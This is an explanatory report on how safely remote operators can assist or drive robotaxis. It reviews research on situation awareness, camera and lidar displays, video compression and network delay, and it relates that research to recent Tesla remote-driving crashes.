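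Motorhead puts Tesla's driverless distance at nearly 2 million miles through September 2026. If all three cars in the crashes since May were operating without a safety monitor, the service as a whole has had roughly one crash per 650,000 miles. That rate depends on both how often a car needs a remote driver and how often the remote driver hits something, so Tesla could lower it by sending staff to more of its stuck cars, even if its remote drivers got no better.

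Comparisons with other companies also don't show how safely a person can drive from a distance. Motorhead looked at more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 and found none in which a remote operator was driving at the time of a crash. That is to be expected, since Waymo says it has never used remote driving.

It is also unclear whether the ADS would have done better in the same places. Alvarez reproduces accounts of two collisions in January 2026 with the ADS driving. In one, the car reversed into a wooden pole at 1 mph after meeting a blocked alley, and in the other, its mirror struck a parked tow truck at 4 mph on a narrow street. Remote operators mostly take over where the ADS could not continue, so their drives are likely to be harder than average.

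The reports show that remote drivers have hit fixed objects at walking pace, in conditions that Tesla's checks allowed. They do not include what the operators' screens showed or how long the connection delay was. Noah Goodall, an independent researcher on self-driving vehicles, told WIRED that the first two crashes raise questions about both.

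## Understanding a scene the operator was not watching

A remote operator usually connects to a vehicle just after its trip has gone wrong. Before advising the vehicle or driving it, the operator has to find the relevant objects, work out why the vehicle stopped, and predict what the people around it will do. A driver who had come down the same street would already know much of this.

### The out-of-the-loop effect

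People often respond slowly when automation fails and they have to take back a task they had left to it. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions, and varied how much control the person kept. When the expert system failed and people had to decide without it, those with low situation awareness took longer. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people take in less because they are following the machine's decisions instead of making their own.

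One possible response is to keep people involved by leaving them part of the task. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explores this approach through intermediate arrangements in which a person and a computer share control. That could help a pilot or the driver of a Level 3 car, but it does little for a robotaxi's remote operator, who has no part in the trip until the request arrives.

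Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) argue in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* that a remote operator "drops in" with no earlier exposure to the vehicle or the street, and so has to build situation awareness from nothing. This differs from Endsley's account, in which a person accumulates awareness over the course of a mission. The remote operator may have some advantages, since the vehicle's sensors can pick up things a person in the driver's seat would miss.

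The cause of the difficulty is also different. The people in the 1995 experiment had become passive while the automation worked, whereas a remote operator who has just accepted a request may be fully alert but has no memory of the street. The 1995 result therefore shows what people lose by handing over a task, but not how long a newcomer needs to understand the scene.

### Finding the relevant objects

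People can take in the gist of a scene within milliseconds, but learning where everything is takes much longer. Mutzenich and colleagues' review describes an experiment by Lu and colleagues, who showed people videos of different lengths of a three-lane road and asked them to reproduce the traffic layout. People needed between 7 and 20 seconds of footage to do this.

What people notice also varies. For *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), the same research group asked ten British drivers to watch eight videos shot from a moving car on motorways, main roads, country roads and residential streets. The drivers imagined they were at the wheel and, when each video stopped, described aloud what was happening and what would happen next. The researchers sorted the 8,000 words of description into themes.

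When participants described what was happening, 30% of their references were to the road itself, 23% to manoeuvres, 21% to the driver's own position and decisions, and 21% to other vehicles. Pedestrians and other road users accounted for only 5%, perhaps because few of the videos showed any. Participants had also heard a sample answer that began with houses and trees, which may have encouraged them to describe the surroundings.

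For remote operation, the differences between individuals matter more than these averages. One participant said 90% less than another. Some repeatedly reported speed limits, while others kept to road layouts or the colours of cars. A minority never mentioned an abandoned refuse truck on the verge, although its driver could have been walking along the road ahead. Some of this variation probably reflects how people talk rather than what they notice. But two participants also reported things that were not there: a second roundabout and a car flashing its lights.

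In her doctoral thesis, *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, Mutzenich (2022) tested accuracy with a larger group. She analysed answers from 94 licensed drivers who each watched 16 driving videos online. After each video, they wrote answers to three questions, one for each level of situation awareness. They answered only about half of the questions correctly. When Mutzenich counted only the correct answers that people were confident about, scores fell by more than 25%, so some of the correct answers were partly guesses.

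The participants answered after the video had ended, so the test measured memory as well as understanding. An operator with a live picture can look again but has to know where to look, and extra pictures don't necessarily help with that. Adding a rear-view picture in the corner of the screen lowered the scores slightly, though Mutzenich had expected it to raise them.

### Working out why the vehicle stopped

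An operator can see every object in a scene and still not understand it. Mutzenich and colleagues give the example of a crowd in the road. A driver might edge forward through people who are just blocking the way, but would wait if they had gathered around someone who was hurt. The automated driving system (ADS) may report only that pedestrians are in its path. The operator has to work out what the crowd is doing, and may have joined too late to see it form.

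The review also describes field trials in which Scholtz and colleagues measured how long remote operators took to understand the situation when a semi-autonomous vehicle asked for help in rough terrain. When the vehicle reported "plan failure", for instance because the ground on its planned course was too bumpy, operators took about 29 seconds. When it could not report a cause, they took 162 seconds on average.

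The gap of more than two minutes probably overstates how much time a stated reason saves. The problems a vehicle can diagnose may be easier ones, so operators might have solved them faster even without the reason. Separating the two effects would require showing operators the same situations with and without it.

The equipment was also slower than a modern robotaxi's. Mutzenich's thesis describes early field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles in which operators began by looking around with the vehicle's camera, and the automatic panning added a fixed 18 seconds. A car with cameras on all sides avoids that wait, but the operator still has to examine the images, and if the car reports only a "perception error", the operator has little indication of which one to start with.

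### Predicting what others will do

Prediction requires judging speed, which is hard to do from a video. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, people needed 20 seconds or more to assess how fast other cars were moving relative to their own. Some participants in Mutzenich and colleagues' video study misjudged even their own car's speed. One believed it was going well over 30 mph when it was keeping to the limit. Another thought there was enough time to get through a green light, a judgment that might have led a remote driver to accelerate.

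People also predict what others will do by guessing what they know or intend. Participants who saw a parcel company's logo on the van ahead inferred that its driver was looking for an address and would soon stop. One worried that a young woman swinging a bag might step into the road without looking. Such remarks were rare, but a remote operator has to make the same kind of judgment when deciding whether a pedestrian has noticed the car.

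Expectations can also mislead. One participant saw an ambulance early in a video and expected an accident further along the road, but there wasn't one. Another said "I" had signalled before passing some parked vehicles. The video didn't show this, and the participant presumably assumed it because drivers normally signal.

These examples bear on a disagreement about how awareness develops. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) follows Endsley's original model, in which a person must reach each level of awareness before the next. Mutzenich and colleagues found that people mixed the levels freely, and that their idea of what was happening influenced what they noticed. Endsley has since rejected a strict step-by-step reading of the model. If the levels influence each other, an operator who starts with the wrong explanation may overlook an object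 that contradicts it.

### Measuring how long an operator needs

The standard test of situation awareness freezes a simulation and asks the person what is going on. Linkov and Vanžura (2021), in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, point out that researchers can't interrupt a remote driver like this on a public road, and recommend eye tracking and trained observers instead. However, knowing where people look doesn't prove they have understood what they see. Most of the available measurements of how long operators take to understand a scene therefore come from videos and simulators.

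Another experiment in Mutzenich's thesis most closely resembles a remote assistance request. She parked a car at dead ends, closed gates, roadworks and other obstructions, and filmed each scene for about half a minute with a 360-degree camera on the roof. Fifty-two people watched 60 of these videos, half on a monitor and half in a virtual-reality headset. They had to decide whether the car should continue, turn left, turn right or reverse, and press a key as soon as they knew.

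Data from 47 participants were usable. On the monitor, they took 5.81 seconds on average and had an estimated 92% chance of making a correct decision. In the headset, they took 4.65 seconds on average and had an estimated 96% chance. Part of the time difference may be because participants had to drag the monitor view with a mouse but could look around in the headset by turning their heads.

Decisions to reverse took about 49% longer on the monitor than decisions to continue. Participants were told to reverse only when there was no other way out, so they had to rule out the other three options first. Scenes with closed gates also took about a quarter longer than construction scenes. The time an operator needs thus depends on how much of the street they have to check before they can decide safely, as well as on how quickly they can see the obstacle.

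Real requests would probably take longer than these. The research team had discarded 22 videos because the right answer was debatable. The participants knew that the car had stopped and which way it wanted to go, they faced no transmission delay, and they didn't have to judge when it was safe to move, since the imagined car would do that. Even so, the monitor results imply that they chose the wrong direction in roughly one decision out of 12.

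*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes a design that requires participants to understand more of the scene. They monitor a simulated ground vehicle or drone through a screen, vibrations or both. After an alert, they press a key when they feel ready, then report how many hazards are converging, where they are, and in what order they will arrive. The design measures both how long participants take and what they get wrong. However, they have no time limit, and the vehicle has already been moving for about ten seconds when the alert comes. A robotaxi operator may have limited time to respond and no such warm-up.

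Time pressure and switching between vehicles are harder to study, because both usually increase at once. In Colley and colleagues' roadworks experiment, participants had 120 seconds whether they were helping one car or four, so four cars left only 30 seconds for each. Pilot tests had shown that four requests were highly demanding. In the main experiment, participants could handle several requests, but their performance worsened, and they left cars waiting longest when four requests came at once. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of less time from that of switching. It probably also understates the difficulty of switching in real traffic, because all four cars were approaching much the same roadworks, whereas an operator who switches from a car near a school to one in a car park has to learn a new scene.

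### Comparison with drivers inside the car

Researchers have measured takeovers in Level 3 cars far more often. The table compares some of their results with the times for people who watched a scene remotely. The monitor and headset times come from Mutzenich's thesis, and the others come from Mutzenich and colleagues' review.

| Task | Where the person was | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to a takeover request on the road | Driver's seat | About 3 seconds |
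| Resume control after playing on a tablet | Driver's seat | 5–8 seconds |
| Feel safe enough to take manual control | Driving simulation | About 12 seconds |
| Choose a direction for a stopped car | Headset | 4.65 seconds |
| Choose a direction for a stopped car | Monitor | 5.81 seconds |
| Reproduce the traffic layout | Watching a video | 7–20 seconds |
| Judge other cars' relative speeds | Watching a video | 20 seconds or more |
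| Understand a field vehicle's problem, cause stated | Remote station | About 29 seconds |
| Understand a field vehicle's problem, cause not stated | Remote station | 162 seconds |

The times measure different things, so the table can't give one figure for how much being remote slows an operator. A driver can grip the wheel within 3 seconds without yet knowing what is in the next lane. The monitor time of under 6 seconds is similar to that of a takeover in the car, but it covers one decision about a stationary vehicle, while the driver in the car must also steer and brake in moving traffic.

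Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, show why how quickly someone takes over is a poor measure on its own, even for drivers who are in the car. In a driving simulator, 57 people did a memory task of varying difficulty while the car drove itself along a motorway with a speed limit of 100 km/h. The car beeped seven seconds before it would have hit a crash scene ahead, and the participant had to take over and change lanes.

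Across 466 usable takeovers, drivers with better situation awareness responded faster. But the quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity, the gap between what a driver can manage and what the situation demands. Drivers with more spare capacity generally rated their own takeovers better and followed better paths. The researchers warn that a quick response can involve abrupt braking, which puts the vehicles behind at risk.

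The distinction between speed and quality should hold for remote operators too. Someone already busy with another car may respond quickly but badly. But the 7-second figure does not apply to remote operators. Lu and colleagues' participants needed at least that long just to learn a traffic layout from video, and the simulator drivers had the road in front of them before the alert, which a remote operator would not. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 194 metres in 7 seconds.

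### Aids that could shorten the search

Stopping the vehicle first is the most dependable remedy, because it doesn't require the operator to understand the scene any faster. Cummings and colleagues, as cited by Colley and colleagues, consider it unsafe to make a remote operator take over at high speed within seconds. They think remote takeovers may be acceptable when the vehicle is moving at less than 10 mph or has already pulled over. Whenever Mutzenich's participants chose a direction, the car was stopped, which may be one reason they did so well.

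Stopping does shift some of the burden to other people. In Colley and colleagues' simulation, a car that waited too long for instructions caused a traffic jam in its lane. If a robotaxi has stopped just beyond a bend, an operator who takes 162 seconds to understand the problem leaves it there for nearly three minutes, but one who takes 29 seconds may get it moving before much traffic arrives.

Stating the reason for the request has the most direct evidence, although that evidence comes from Scholtz and colleagues' comparison, which has the weakness already described. Tener and Lanir, who studied remote driving, also recommend displaying the reason prominently, and Colley and colleagues drew on this for their interface. The advice is sensible when the vehicle has correctly identified the problem. If it has mistaken exhaust smoke for a solid object, as happened in one British trial, the message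 "object ahead" would mislead the operator about the street even though it accurately reports the vehicle's reasoning.

Replaying the last few seconds should help especially with the other two levels. A recording can show whether a van has just parked or has been there all along, and which way a pedestrian was walking before disappearing behind it. Waymo already lets its agents rewind, but none of the experiments discussed here tested replay, so its benefit is a reasonable guess. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that a clip of two or three seconds would be too short for judging speeds. The live scene may change while the operator watches a 20-second clip at normal speed. Playing the clip faster would save time but could distort the speeds the operator needs to judge.

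Showing the vehicle's planned path lets the operator see what it will do after they answer. In a Swedish project that Colley and colleagues describe, 15 people monitored ten automated trucks and helped with five events. They complained that they had too little information and were unsure when a truck could take over again. Colley and colleagues therefore told their own participants when the car had resumed driving.

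Their participants also preferred choosing among paths the software offered. That result shows that the method is easy to use, but not that it helps operators understand the scene. The researchers did not include a dedicated measure of situation awareness, and the simulated car didn't check whether a chosen path would lead out of the roadworks. A person could quickly pick a plausible path without noticing why it would fail.

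### When the question narrows the search

A specific question saves time because the operator knows which part of the scene to examine, but the operator may then neglect the rest. If the question is whether the car may pass a stationary van, an operator may check the gap beside the van and overlook a child behind it. A short question also doesn't guarantee a careful look at the part it concerns. The Austin agent was asked about a school bus and answered that question wrongly.

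*Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants* reports lower situation awareness among operators who had been given an expectation about what they would meet. Those who expected densely spread obstacles scored 71.58 on a freeze-and-ask test, against 79.92 for those who expected few. Both groups had an expectation, so the scores don't show how much awareness an operator loses by having one. Armoured-vehicle crews also do a different job from robotaxi agents, but the result is consistent with the behaviour of the participant who saw an ambulance and began looking for an accident.

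The danger is greatest when the vehicle's account of the scene is wrong. If an ADS has failed to detect a cyclist, its question to the operator won't include the cyclist. An operator who looks only where the question points may then miss the cyclist too, so the human check adds little. Leaving out the question would avoid this, but might bring back the much longer search that Scholtz and colleagues recorded.

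A developer could keep the question and ask the operator to check the surroundings before the answer buttons become active. This would add a few seconds to every session, including the many in which nothing is wrong. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how often operators miss something the question doesn't mention, which a developer could measure by adding misleading questions to training sessions and counting how many operators notice.

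## What cameras and screens leave out

Even an operator who knows where to look sees only what the cameras record and the network delivers. Video leaves out part of the street and nearly everything a driver would feel through the seat. These losses lead to different mistakes, and a display that makes up for one loss can make another worse.

### Losses between the street and the screen

A driver can lean forward to see past a parked van, but a remote operator depends on where the engineers mounted the cameras. Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation*, compared camera positions at a simulated city junction. From the driver's position in a shuttle bus, pedestrians walking beside the bus came into view only once they were 7.7 metres ahead of it. A camera 30 metres up, pointing straight down, showed them when they were 15.8 metres behind it.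 But the high camera showed oncoming traffic only within 69.5 metres, while the view from the driver's position reached 116 metres. For a car approaching at 40 km/h, that cuts the warning from about 10 seconds to 6.

An ordinary screen also shows both eyes the same flat picture, which removes a cue people use to judge distance. Schippers, Schrank and colleagues (2025), in *A Motion for No Motion*, had 20 people drive a Toyota Prius around a closed track, both from inside the car and from a remote station. When driving remotely, they stopped further from a stop line and left more room when passing an obstacle than when they drove from inside the car. Both errors seem cautious, although on a narrow street, leaving extra room on one side means leaving less on the other.

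A remote operator also can't feel the car's speed or the slope of the road, and Linkov and Vanžura recommend testing remote drivers specifically on both. An operator who underestimates speed may brake too late or enter a turn too fast.

Without outside sound, an operator may miss a siren or a shout from someone beside the vehicle. There is little evidence on how much sound helps. Mutzenich varied sound in her rear-view experiment, but her summary mentions an effect only for the rear-view picture. Schippers and colleagues gave their remote drivers sound from a microphone in the car on every drive, so their results can't isolate its effect.

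*Revisiting Direct Control* (Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki, 2026) notes that cameras also work poorly in darkness and when facing the sun. A faster network can't restore detail that the camera never recorded. Compression then removes more detail, and small or distant objects can blur into the background.

### Whether a moving seat helps

Schippers and colleagues tested whether motion could replace some of the lost sensations. On one remote drive, a platform under the seat reproduced the car's movements, and on another it stayed still. Participants sensed the road surface better when the platform moved, but the motion did not significantly change their steering, accuracy in any of the driving tasks, workload or situation awareness.

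Remote driving was much harder than driving from inside the car. Workload scores were roughly 70% higher without the platform and more than 80% higher with it. Situation awareness scores were over 30% higher in the car than in either remote condition.

The track measured only about 50 by 20 metres and had no other traffic, and remote drivers were limited to 11 km/h. A car moving that slowly gives weak physical cues, so a motion platform might help more on a fast road. Some participants also noticed that what they saw and what they felt were out of sync. The researchers estimated the round-trip latency at 100 to 400 milliseconds. Their paper gives contradictory accounts of whether people drove faster remotely or in the car, so it doesn't show how the loss of motion affects speed. For a company that only moves stuck cars at walking pace, the experiment is still a good reason not to buy a motion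 platform. Vay's drivers work at city speeds, which the experiment did not cover.

### Panels, panoramas and headsets

The simplest display shows each camera's picture in a separate panel, and the operator has to combine them. Mutzenich and colleagues expect several flat monitors to increase the operator's workload. Mutzenich's participants did slightly worse when they had an extra rear-view picture.

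A panorama joins the cameras' pictures into one, so the operator doesn't have to work out how they fit together. But the image can look distorted at the edges, and if pictures from neighbouring cameras don't line up, a cyclist crossing the join could briefly appear in the wrong place. Software can also project the video onto a virtual sphere around the operator. *Adaptive Video Configuration and Bitrate Allocation* (2021) cites a long-term study in which this increased operators' feeling of being in the scene, but that doesn't mean they judged distances or hazards more accurately.

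A headset lets the operator look around by turning their head. It beat a mouse-controlled monitor view in Mutzenich's experiment with stopped cars, but it might have lost much of its advantage against a set of screens showing every direction at once. How the operator controls the view also seems to matter with robots. *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence* (2026) found that the method of controlling the camera affected performance and experience more consistently than the method of moving the robot.

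### Views from above

Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, producing a cloud of points that software can draw from any angle, including from above the vehicle, where there is no camera. This view keeps distances to scale, and it works in the dark because lidar supplies its own light. But the points lack the colour and fine detail of a camera image, so the operator can't tell whether a brake light is on and may struggle to tell a child from a post of the same height.

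In *Bird's Eye View Effect on Situational Awareness in Remote Driving*, Boker and Lanir (2023) compared an ordinary forward view with two layouts that added a view from above. According to Kuczma and colleagues, the 150 participants took part online and did not control a vehicle. The added view did not improve situation awareness, and in some cases it made important features of the surroundings harder to see.

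Schrank and colleagues tested the camera positions at their simulated junction with 37 people acting as remote assistants for the shuttle bus. The traffic signals had failed, and participants had to press a button when they saw a gap long enough for the bus to turn left. Neither the view from above nor the third-person view from above and behind the bus significantly improved situation awareness or reduced collisions compared with the driver's view.

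In fog, one of the two raised views did worse, but the paper is inconsistent about which. It is the third-person view in one part of the discussion and the view from above in another, and the table of camera positions appears to swap the two. The camera 30 metres up is more likely to have done worse, because visibility in the fog was only 25 metres.

### Kuczma and colleagues' field experiment

Kuczma and colleagues had 18 people drive a real, car-sized electric vehicle around an obstacle course in a car park. Participants parked between cones, made a tight turn, steered through a chicane and stopped at a line. Each drove one lap with each of three views, in a varied order:

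- a front camera picture with side cameras on separate panels
- a lidar point cloud drawn from 7 metres above the vehicle, with colours for distance
- front camera video alongside a lidar view from 11 metres directly above

The researchers call the third view "fusion", but the operator saw two separate pictures. All three views included a line showing where the current steering angle would take the vehicle.

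| Average result | Cameras | Lidar | Camera and lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lap time | 149 s | 168 s | 144 s |
| Collisions per lap | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Distance from stop line | 45 cm | 28 cm | 27 cm |
| Distance from centre of parking space | 152 cm | 187 cm | 145 cm |
| Workload (0–100, lower is better) | 42.7 | 48.0 | 34.6 |
| Usability (0–100, higher is better) | 64.7 | 51.1 | 77.9 |

Participants clearly preferred the combined view. Its usability score was significantly higher than those of the other two views, and it was the only one above 68, a common threshold for acceptable usability. However, its lap times and workload were significantly better only when compared with lidar alone. Its 5-second lap-time advantage over the cameras could be due to chance.

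Kuczma and colleagues' collision data don't support their conclusion that the combined view maximises safety margins. Collisions did not differ significantly between any of the views, and drivers using the combined view hit slightly more obstacles on average than those using the cameras. The researchers also removed about 7% of the data points as outliers so that extreme manoeuvres would not distort the results, but those manoeuvres may matter most in a safety study.

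The course was 40 metres long, with fixed obstacles and good light. Participants averaged about 24 years old, and most were students. They had practised on the course until they felt comfortable, so the experiment did not test how well a view helps someone understand an unfamiliar street. The control station was in the same car park, and its video link had a one-way delay of no more than 25 milliseconds. Nobody measured the total delay, including software and screens, but a mobile network would probably have added to it.

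The camera setup may also have put the camera-only view at a disadvantage. The cameras were 0.6 metres above the ground, in positions chosen for automated driving, and sent 15 frames per second. Higher cameras might have made the ground around the cones easier to see and narrowed the gap in usability.

### Driving compared with watching

Kuczma and colleagues present their result as a challenge to Boker and Lanir's. The results probably differ because Kuczma and colleagues' participants were driving. When a driver steers, the view from above changes in response, and the driver can learn from each movement how the points relate to the vehicle. The driver can also use the view immediately, for example to check the gap between a rear corner and a cone. A person who only watches has to make sense of an unfamiliar angle without this feedback, while dividing attention between two pictures.

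Another difference is that Boker and Lanir tested situation awareness, which Kuczma and colleagues did not measure. A view from above could make cones easier to avoid but a traffic light harder to notice, so both results could be right. A proper test of the explanation would need one group to drive and another to watch, with the same display and street.

If the explanation is correct, the benefit may not extend to remote assistance. A Waymo or Motional agent who answers a question about a stopped car is more like Boker and Lanir's viewers than someone steering around cones. The people who approved left turns for Schrank and colleagues' bus made real decisions but did not steer, and the view from above did not improve their awareness either.

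### How far video quality can fall

All the cameras on a vehicle share its mobile connection. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) puts the average capacity of a 4G connection for remote operation at 3 to 8 megabits per second. In an experiment, Georg and colleagues split either 15 or 5 megabits per second among six cameras. The difference in video quality affected people's situation awareness, their estimates of the vehicle's position in its lane, and their decisions about whether it could safely continue.

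Hoffmann, Willert and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the Influence of Image Quality on Operator Reaction Times*, looked for the point at which compression becomes dangerous. They showed 34 people street videos at five quality settings. Participants kept a foot on the brake pedal and pressed it when a ball rolled into the road from a hidden spot. They reacted in about 575 milliseconds at the two best settings, which were nearly identical. At the next setting they took 607 milliseconds, which was not significantly slower, but at the two worst they took 729 and 939. At 30 mph, a car would travel nearly 5 metres further before braking with the slowest of these reaction times than with the fastest.

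Only one participant failed to react to a ball, and only once, at the worst setting. Heavy compression slowed people's reactions well before it made them miss the hazard. But they were expecting something to happen, were not driving, and found the ball easy to spot because it moved. Several thought a stationary object would be harder to see. Participants' ratings of picture quality fell one setting before their reactions slowed, so an operator's complaint about the picture could be a useful early warning.

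The effect of compression on crashes is less clear. Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer had 25 people drive in a simulator and found no reliable difference in crashes between video at 2,000 and 500 kilobits per second. Crashes were so rare that the rate at the higher bitrate could have been anywhere from about a fifth to more than three times the rate at the lower one. The researchers also write that poorer video raised heart rates, but their table of results implies the opposite.

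A developer could instead monitor video quality automatically, but a single score for the whole picture can mislead. For *Beyond VMAF* (2026), Trautmannsheimer, Grauberger and Diermeyer collected ratings of compressed driving videos from 264 participants in an online study. They used the ratings to retrain VMAF, a Netflix tool that predicts how viewers will rate a video's quality. This reduced its prediction error by 15%, but some videos still scored well despite visible damage in areas important for driving. Blur that hardly matters in the sky could hide a person at a crossing. The team also found no suitable footage of bad weather at night, when an operator might most need a warning.

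### Keeping road users visible

One way to save data is to preserve quality only where it matters. *Optimizing traffic signs and lights visibility for the teleoperation of autonomous vehicles* (2024) describes a computer in the car that finds the parts of the picture most important for safe driving and compresses them less than the background. *SEG-JPEG* (2026) proposes sending a greyscale picture with vehicles highlighted in blue, pedestrians in red and bicycles in green.

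People may not need to see a scene in full detail. In the two user studies in *How different levels of semantic segmentation affect human perception of driving scenes*, scenes with only selected types of object coloured in often worked as well as a realistic view, and sometimes better. In every scenario, participants in *Data rate reduction for video streams in teleoperated driving* rated at least one reduced-data setting as driveable, although they judged the video without using it to drive.

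Schrank and colleagues tested a related aid, boxes drawn around the relevant road users. Fog increased collisions when there were no boxes, but with them, performance and situation awareness were similar in fog and clear weather. With the boxes on, participants took longer to decide, perhaps because they checked each road user before letting the bus turn.

These aids work only if the software detects the road users. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) reports that heavy compression with H.265, a common video format, made bicycles nearly undetectable to software, so it makes sense to run the detection in the car, on the original video. But if the car has stopped because its software failed to recognise an object, that object could have no box around it or fall in the most heavily compressed part of the picture.

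## Delay and loss of the connection

The picture on a remote operator's screen is always slightly out of date. If someone steps off the kerb in front of a remotely driven car, the operator sees it a fraction of a second late, and the brake command then takes time to reach the car, which keeps moving during both delays.

### Where the time goes

Round-trip delay has six parts:

round trip = camera + encoding + uplink + display + downlink + actuation

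The uplink carries the video to the workstation, and the downlink carries the operator's command to the vehicle. At 30 frames per second, the camera adds up to 33 milliseconds of delay, because it may not capture an event until the next frame. The brakes or steering also take a moment to respond, and the operator's reaction time comes on top of these delays.

The network isn't always the largest part of the delay. In *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks*, Neumeier, Walelgne and colleagues (2019) measured a median round trip of 55 milliseconds for small test messages over about 5,200 km of driving in Germany. They allowed roughly another 50 milliseconds for sensors and actuators. Video takes longer than such messages, even without a mobile network. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues ran the video chain for their driving simulator on a single workstation, and a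 turn of the steering wheel still took an average of 413 milliseconds to show on the screen.

The vehicle's video usually takes longer to arrive than the operator's commands. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles*, a 2026 paper, reports a delay of about 300 milliseconds from vehicle to operator over a 4G network and 100 in the other direction. Motional's figures are similar, at 300 and 80, for a round trip of 380 milliseconds.

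At 10 mph (4.5 metres per second), a car travels about 1.7 metres during a delay of 0.38 seconds. At 30 mph it travels 5.1 metres, 4 of them before the hazard appears on the screen. The table adds 0.575 seconds for the operator to react, followed by moderate braking at 3 metres per second squared. The reaction time is what Hoffmann and colleagues' participants needed with clear video and a foot on the brake pedal.

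| Distance covered | 10 mph | 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| During the 0.38-second round trip | 1.7 m | 5.1 m |
| With the operator's reaction time added | 4.3 m | 12.8 m |
| With braking added | 7.6 m | 42.8 m |

A driver in the car with the same reactions would stop only 1.7 or 5.1 metres sooner. At 30 mph, the delay increases the total stopping distance by about 14%. That could be enough to hit someone, but delay can do more harm to steering because its effects build up.

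### Why late pictures upset steering

Suppose a car drifts left and the remote driver steers right. Because of the delay, the screen still shows the car drifting after the correction has begun to work, so the driver steers further right. The car then swings past the middle of the lane, and the driver corrects too far the other way. If the delay is long enough, each swing can be wider than the last.

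*Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) reports 180 simulated runs in which an automatic lane-keeping program replaced the human driver. The program stayed in its lane reliably with a one-way video delay of up to 150 milliseconds, but the share of completed runs fell sharply between 150 and 225 milliseconds. Delaying the commands as well made the car unstable sooner. These limits don't apply directly to people, who can slow down or anticipate a bend, but the experiment shows that control can fail suddenly as delay increases.

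Operators working with a delay can avoid overcorrecting by pausing after each movement to see its result. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured how delay affected the time people took to do a simple task with a remote manipulator. Ferrell's follow-up, *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1965), found that most operators adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy without being told to, making a movement, waiting for the delayed result, and then moving again. Ferrell could predict how long a task would take with a delay from measurements made without one. Each wait adds roughly one delay, so a 20-second task with ten waits would take about 50 seconds with a three-second delay.

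An operator freeing a stuck car can work in the same way, rolling it half a metre, then stopping to check the video. Tesla's "nudge" command seems well suited to this. A remote driver in city traffic can't stop after every steering movement.

### How much delay drivers can handle

The best-known experiment on remote driving is reported in *Teleoperation* (Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues, 2019). Twenty-eight people drove in a simulator with added delays of 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds, on tasks that included parking, a double curve and a course marked by pylons. A delay of 150 milliseconds did not significantly worsen their driving, but 300 milliseconds clearly did, especially on the pylon course. In simpler or slower tasks, even 300 milliseconds was often tolerable.

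Lim, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System*, tested more levels of delay. Twenty licensed drivers steered a simulated car through a double lane change lined with 30 cones. Each driver completed five runs at each of seven constant delays, for a total of 700 runs.

| Added delay | Average time | Average deviation from the ideal path (no delay = 1) |
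|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 5.4 s | 1.0 |
| 100 ms | 6.2 s | 0.9 |
| 200 ms | 6.6 s | 1.0 |
| 300 ms | 6.6 s | 1.0 |
| 400 ms | 6.5 s | 1.2 |
| 500 ms | 5.7 s | 1.6 |
| 900 ms | 5.4 s | 3.7 |

With delays of up to 300 milliseconds, drivers took longer but steered about as accurately as before. At longer delays they sped up again, strayed further from the path and hit more cones. The researchers think they began to put finishing ahead of safety. The table's time for the 900-millisecond delay is an average of the paper's results for three groups of drivers. The paper's overall figure is 3.36 seconds, which doesn't fit those results and is probably a misprint.

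Lim and colleagues put the threshold at 300 milliseconds, but in their comparisons with no delay, the deviation was not significantly larger at 400 milliseconds and first differed significantly at 500. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, a 2025 experiment with a mobile robot, found the first significant loss of both speed and accuracy between 200 and 300 milliseconds.

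These thresholds are hard to compare because a simulator has a delay of its own. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues added 100 or 300 milliseconds to a simulator that already had a delay of 413, so the totals were about 500 and 700. Their 25 participants reversed the steering wheel more often with the longer delay but did not drive significantly slower. The estimated crash rate was 2.3 times as high, but there were so few crashes that the true ratio could have been from 0.7 to 7.6. Since even the shortest delay tested was long, the experiment can't show at what delay driving first becomes unsafe.

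The experiments therefore give reason for caution at delays of around 300 milliseconds, but they don't establish a general safety limit. The tolerable delay also depends on the car's speed, the space around it and the operator's task.

### Constant and varying delay

Lim and colleagues kept each delay constant, so drivers could learn how late the car would respond. On a mobile network, the delay changes from moment to moment, a variation called jitter. Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues tested varying delay and found that it did not consistently make driving worse. In a smaller simulator test with five people, Neumeier, Walelgne and colleagues concluded that a driver could control a car safely if jitter stayed below 150 milliseconds. They also found that controlled driving was nearly impossible when the total delay exceeded 300 milliseconds.

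The researchers allowed a total delay of 300 milliseconds, of which 50 were for sensors and actuators and 250 for the network's round trip. About 96% of the round trips they measured on German roads met the network limit, but about 1% took longer than a second, in which time a car at 30 mph travels 13 metres.

Software can even out jitter by holding back pictures that arrive early, so that every picture appears equally late, but this increases the usual network delay. If the German round-trip times are a guide, that delay would have to rise from 55 to 250 milliseconds to cover 96% of cases, and to about a second to cover 99%. The measurements date from 2017 and newer networks are probably faster, but for remote driving the rare long delays may still matter more than the median.

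### What the companies report

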